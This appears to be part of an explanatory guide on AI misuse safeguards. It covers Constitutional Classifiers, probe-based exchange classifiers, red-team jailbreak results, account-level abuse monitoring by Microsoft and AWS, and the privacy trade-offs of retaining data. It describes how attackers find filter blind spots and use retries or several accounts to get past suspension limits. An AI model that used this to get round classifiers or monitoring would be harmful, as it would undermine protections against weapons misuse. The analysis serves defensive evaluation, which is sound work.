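| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter usually classifies the same text the same way. Sending one blocked message ten times therefore amounts to one attempt, and the chance of success stays at 8%.

However, a filter also tends to miss the same kinds of request repeatedly. Suppose there are 100 styles of request, and the filter always blocks 92 of them and always misses the other eight. Someone who tries ten different styles at random will find a missed one about 58% of the time, which is almost the same as before. But every later request in that style will also get through, whereas if attempts were independent, each later request would still have a 92% chance of being blocked.

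A prompt that gets past the filter can still fail because the model may refuse it, as it did with 89% of Unit 42's jailbreaks. If the filter misses 8% of attempts and the model complies with 11% of those, each attempt has about a 0.9% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would then be about 8% in ten independent attempts and about 59% in 100. An attacker who adapts to the model as well as the filter would probably succeed more often. A filter on the response would lower these chances, and limits on an agent's permissions would reduce the damage from a successful attack.

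### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to withstand attackers who keep trying. They are narrow misuse classifiers, and the published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on many questions in a field. That makes sense because someone trying to build a weapon probably needs answers to a series of questions.

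The "constitution" is a policy, written in ordinary language, that states what the model may and may not help with. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Anthropic uses the policy to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, then trains the classifiers on them. This lets it train a classifier for a rare kind of misuse without waiting for real cases to accumulate.

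The first version, which Anthropic described in January 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But when Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the system, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the protection also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

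### Judging the prompt and response together

The first version's response classifier checked the response without the prompt, so it could pass an answer whose harmful meaning was clear only from the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the response in batches as the model generates it, using the prompt as context. This design needed about 50% more computing power than the earlier one because a larger classifier now checked the responses.

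To reduce the computing required, the researchers added a lightweight first check. It reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the better classifier, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the first check therefore uses some computing time but doesn't by itself block a harmless request. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), this idea goes back at least to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a lightweight layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

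The final version's low-compute check is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probability is *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and *σ* a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

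The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is hard because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score as the model writes. An exchange that ends with weapon instructions may begin with ordinary chemistry. The researchers therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger it. They also weight its errors in proportion to *eᶻ*, where *z* is the averaged score. Tokens that the probe rates as harmless then have little effect, so training doesn't push the probe to flag the ordinary chemistry at the start. A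 high score anywhere in a harmless exchange still incurs a large penalty.

When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people deliberately tried to break the safeguards, two outside classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with an outside classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore caught attacks that either would have missed alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the outside classifiers did.

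### The red-team results

Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to at least six of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table shows how much computation each system used relative to the earlier design, and the share of real-traffic queries it refused.

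| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that answered all eight | Relative cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

These tests are much better evidence about persistent attackers than results from a fixed test set, because the red-teamers could adapt. They took an average of 27 hours to find an attack that got the earlier design to answer all eight questions. They found only one such attack against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. They tested the final system for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find.

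Too few attacks succeeded to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were no better than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading the prompt and response together is stronger. The three newer systems all do this and had eight high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, while the earlier design had 13 in 695,000. However, the systems guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards for the two-stage test.

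Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but this depends on the definition. The introduction to *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, while its results require success on all eight. The one high-risk attack on the final system succeeded on at least six, so it seems to meet the looser definition. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the main test either, but experts working outside the reward programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but Anthropic ran the tests on its own product.

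If the earlier design added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the newer one, at 3.5% of that, adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

The drop in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement, but in the newer paper the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the final system refused about a third fewer. Changes in calibration or measurement probably explain much of the rest of the drop. The 0.05% figure comes from running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It amounts to 500 flags per million queries, and some of the flagged queries may have been harmful.

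### Monitoring accounts

A filter that judges one request at a time treats an attacker's fiftieth attempt like the first. Account-level abuse monitoring adds up the evidence.

As Microsoft described it in July 2025, its system starts with the severity grades from its harm classifiers, then scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. By default, an AI model may review a sample of the flagged text, and Microsoft staff may read it if the automated review's confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

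Even a simple count of blocks can limit retrying. If a host suspended every account after its third block, an attacker with a 92% chance of being blocked on each independent attempt would have only a 22% chance of getting something through before suspension, compared with near certainty if retries were unlimited. With five accounts, the chance would rise to 71%. The host also can't take back an answer that the attacker has already received.

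A company that builds a public chatbot has another problem, because the host's customer is the company, not the person typing. According to a 2024 post on Microsoft's Tech Community blog, abuse monitoring works at the level of the customer's Azure OpenAI resource. The monitoring system may therefore treat all of the ferry company's passengers as one user, and one persistent passenger could get the company a warning. Microsoft also offered a feature that ranks potentially abusive users, but it works only if the customer sends an identifier for each user with its requests. The identifier shouldn't contain sensitive personal data, so the ferry company could use a random number for each passenger.

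Customers can also write their own rules. A post on Microsoft's Tech Community site suggests an alert for three or more injection attempts within ten minutes from a similar internet address. Its sample code groups attempts by day instead, so a customer who copies it will get a different rule. Either rule can catch innocent people, because a programmer whose code triggers a false alarm will probably send it again, and two retries bring the total to three flags.

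A June 2026 copy of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated system that uses classifier results to find violations and recurring behaviour, without storing prompts or responses. Under the November 2026 edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS now keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. AWS doesn't share this stored text with OpenAI or Anthropic. If AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the customer for information, and it can suspend customers who don't reply.

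### The privacy cost

A host can count blocked messages without storing any messages, but the count stays at zero if the filter never flags anything. Finding a harmful purpose in 50 messages that each look innocent generally requires a system that compares their contents.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and responses on its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse that shows up across multiple requests. The policy began in June 2026. Stored traffic can reveal hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, or an espionage campaign spread over many requests. It can also help Anthropic detect stolen credentials, because a thief may use an account differently from its owner. As of November 2026, the policy covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

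The drawback is that a bank's confidential documents or a hospital's patient notes may stay on someone else's servers for a month. Anthropic says that its staff can't read stored conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These controls reduce the risk, but some companies have promised their clients that no outside firm will keep the data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular.

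Customers who object to data retention have fewer options than before. If a Bedrock account set to keep no data calls a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the call and returns an error. Microsoft lets some customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, which ends storage and human review. As of June 2026, these customers had to be managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Microsoft may still run automated checks while it processes each request, but it warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

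Anthropic is developing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The customer keeps the stored text in its cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns in it, and alerts go to the customer's staff. This should work well against a thief with stolen credentials or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer's management is behind the misuse, since the alerts would go to the people responsible. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention, though Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their requests.

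OpenAI wants to detect patterns of misuse across interactions without keeping customers' text. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately, and that some serious risks appear only across several. OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, scans related interactions for misuse and sends the company a narrowly defined warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). When Axios reported this in August, OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers. A narrow signal protects privacy, but it could also make false alarms harder to correct, because a reviewer who can't read the messages has little basis for overruling the system.
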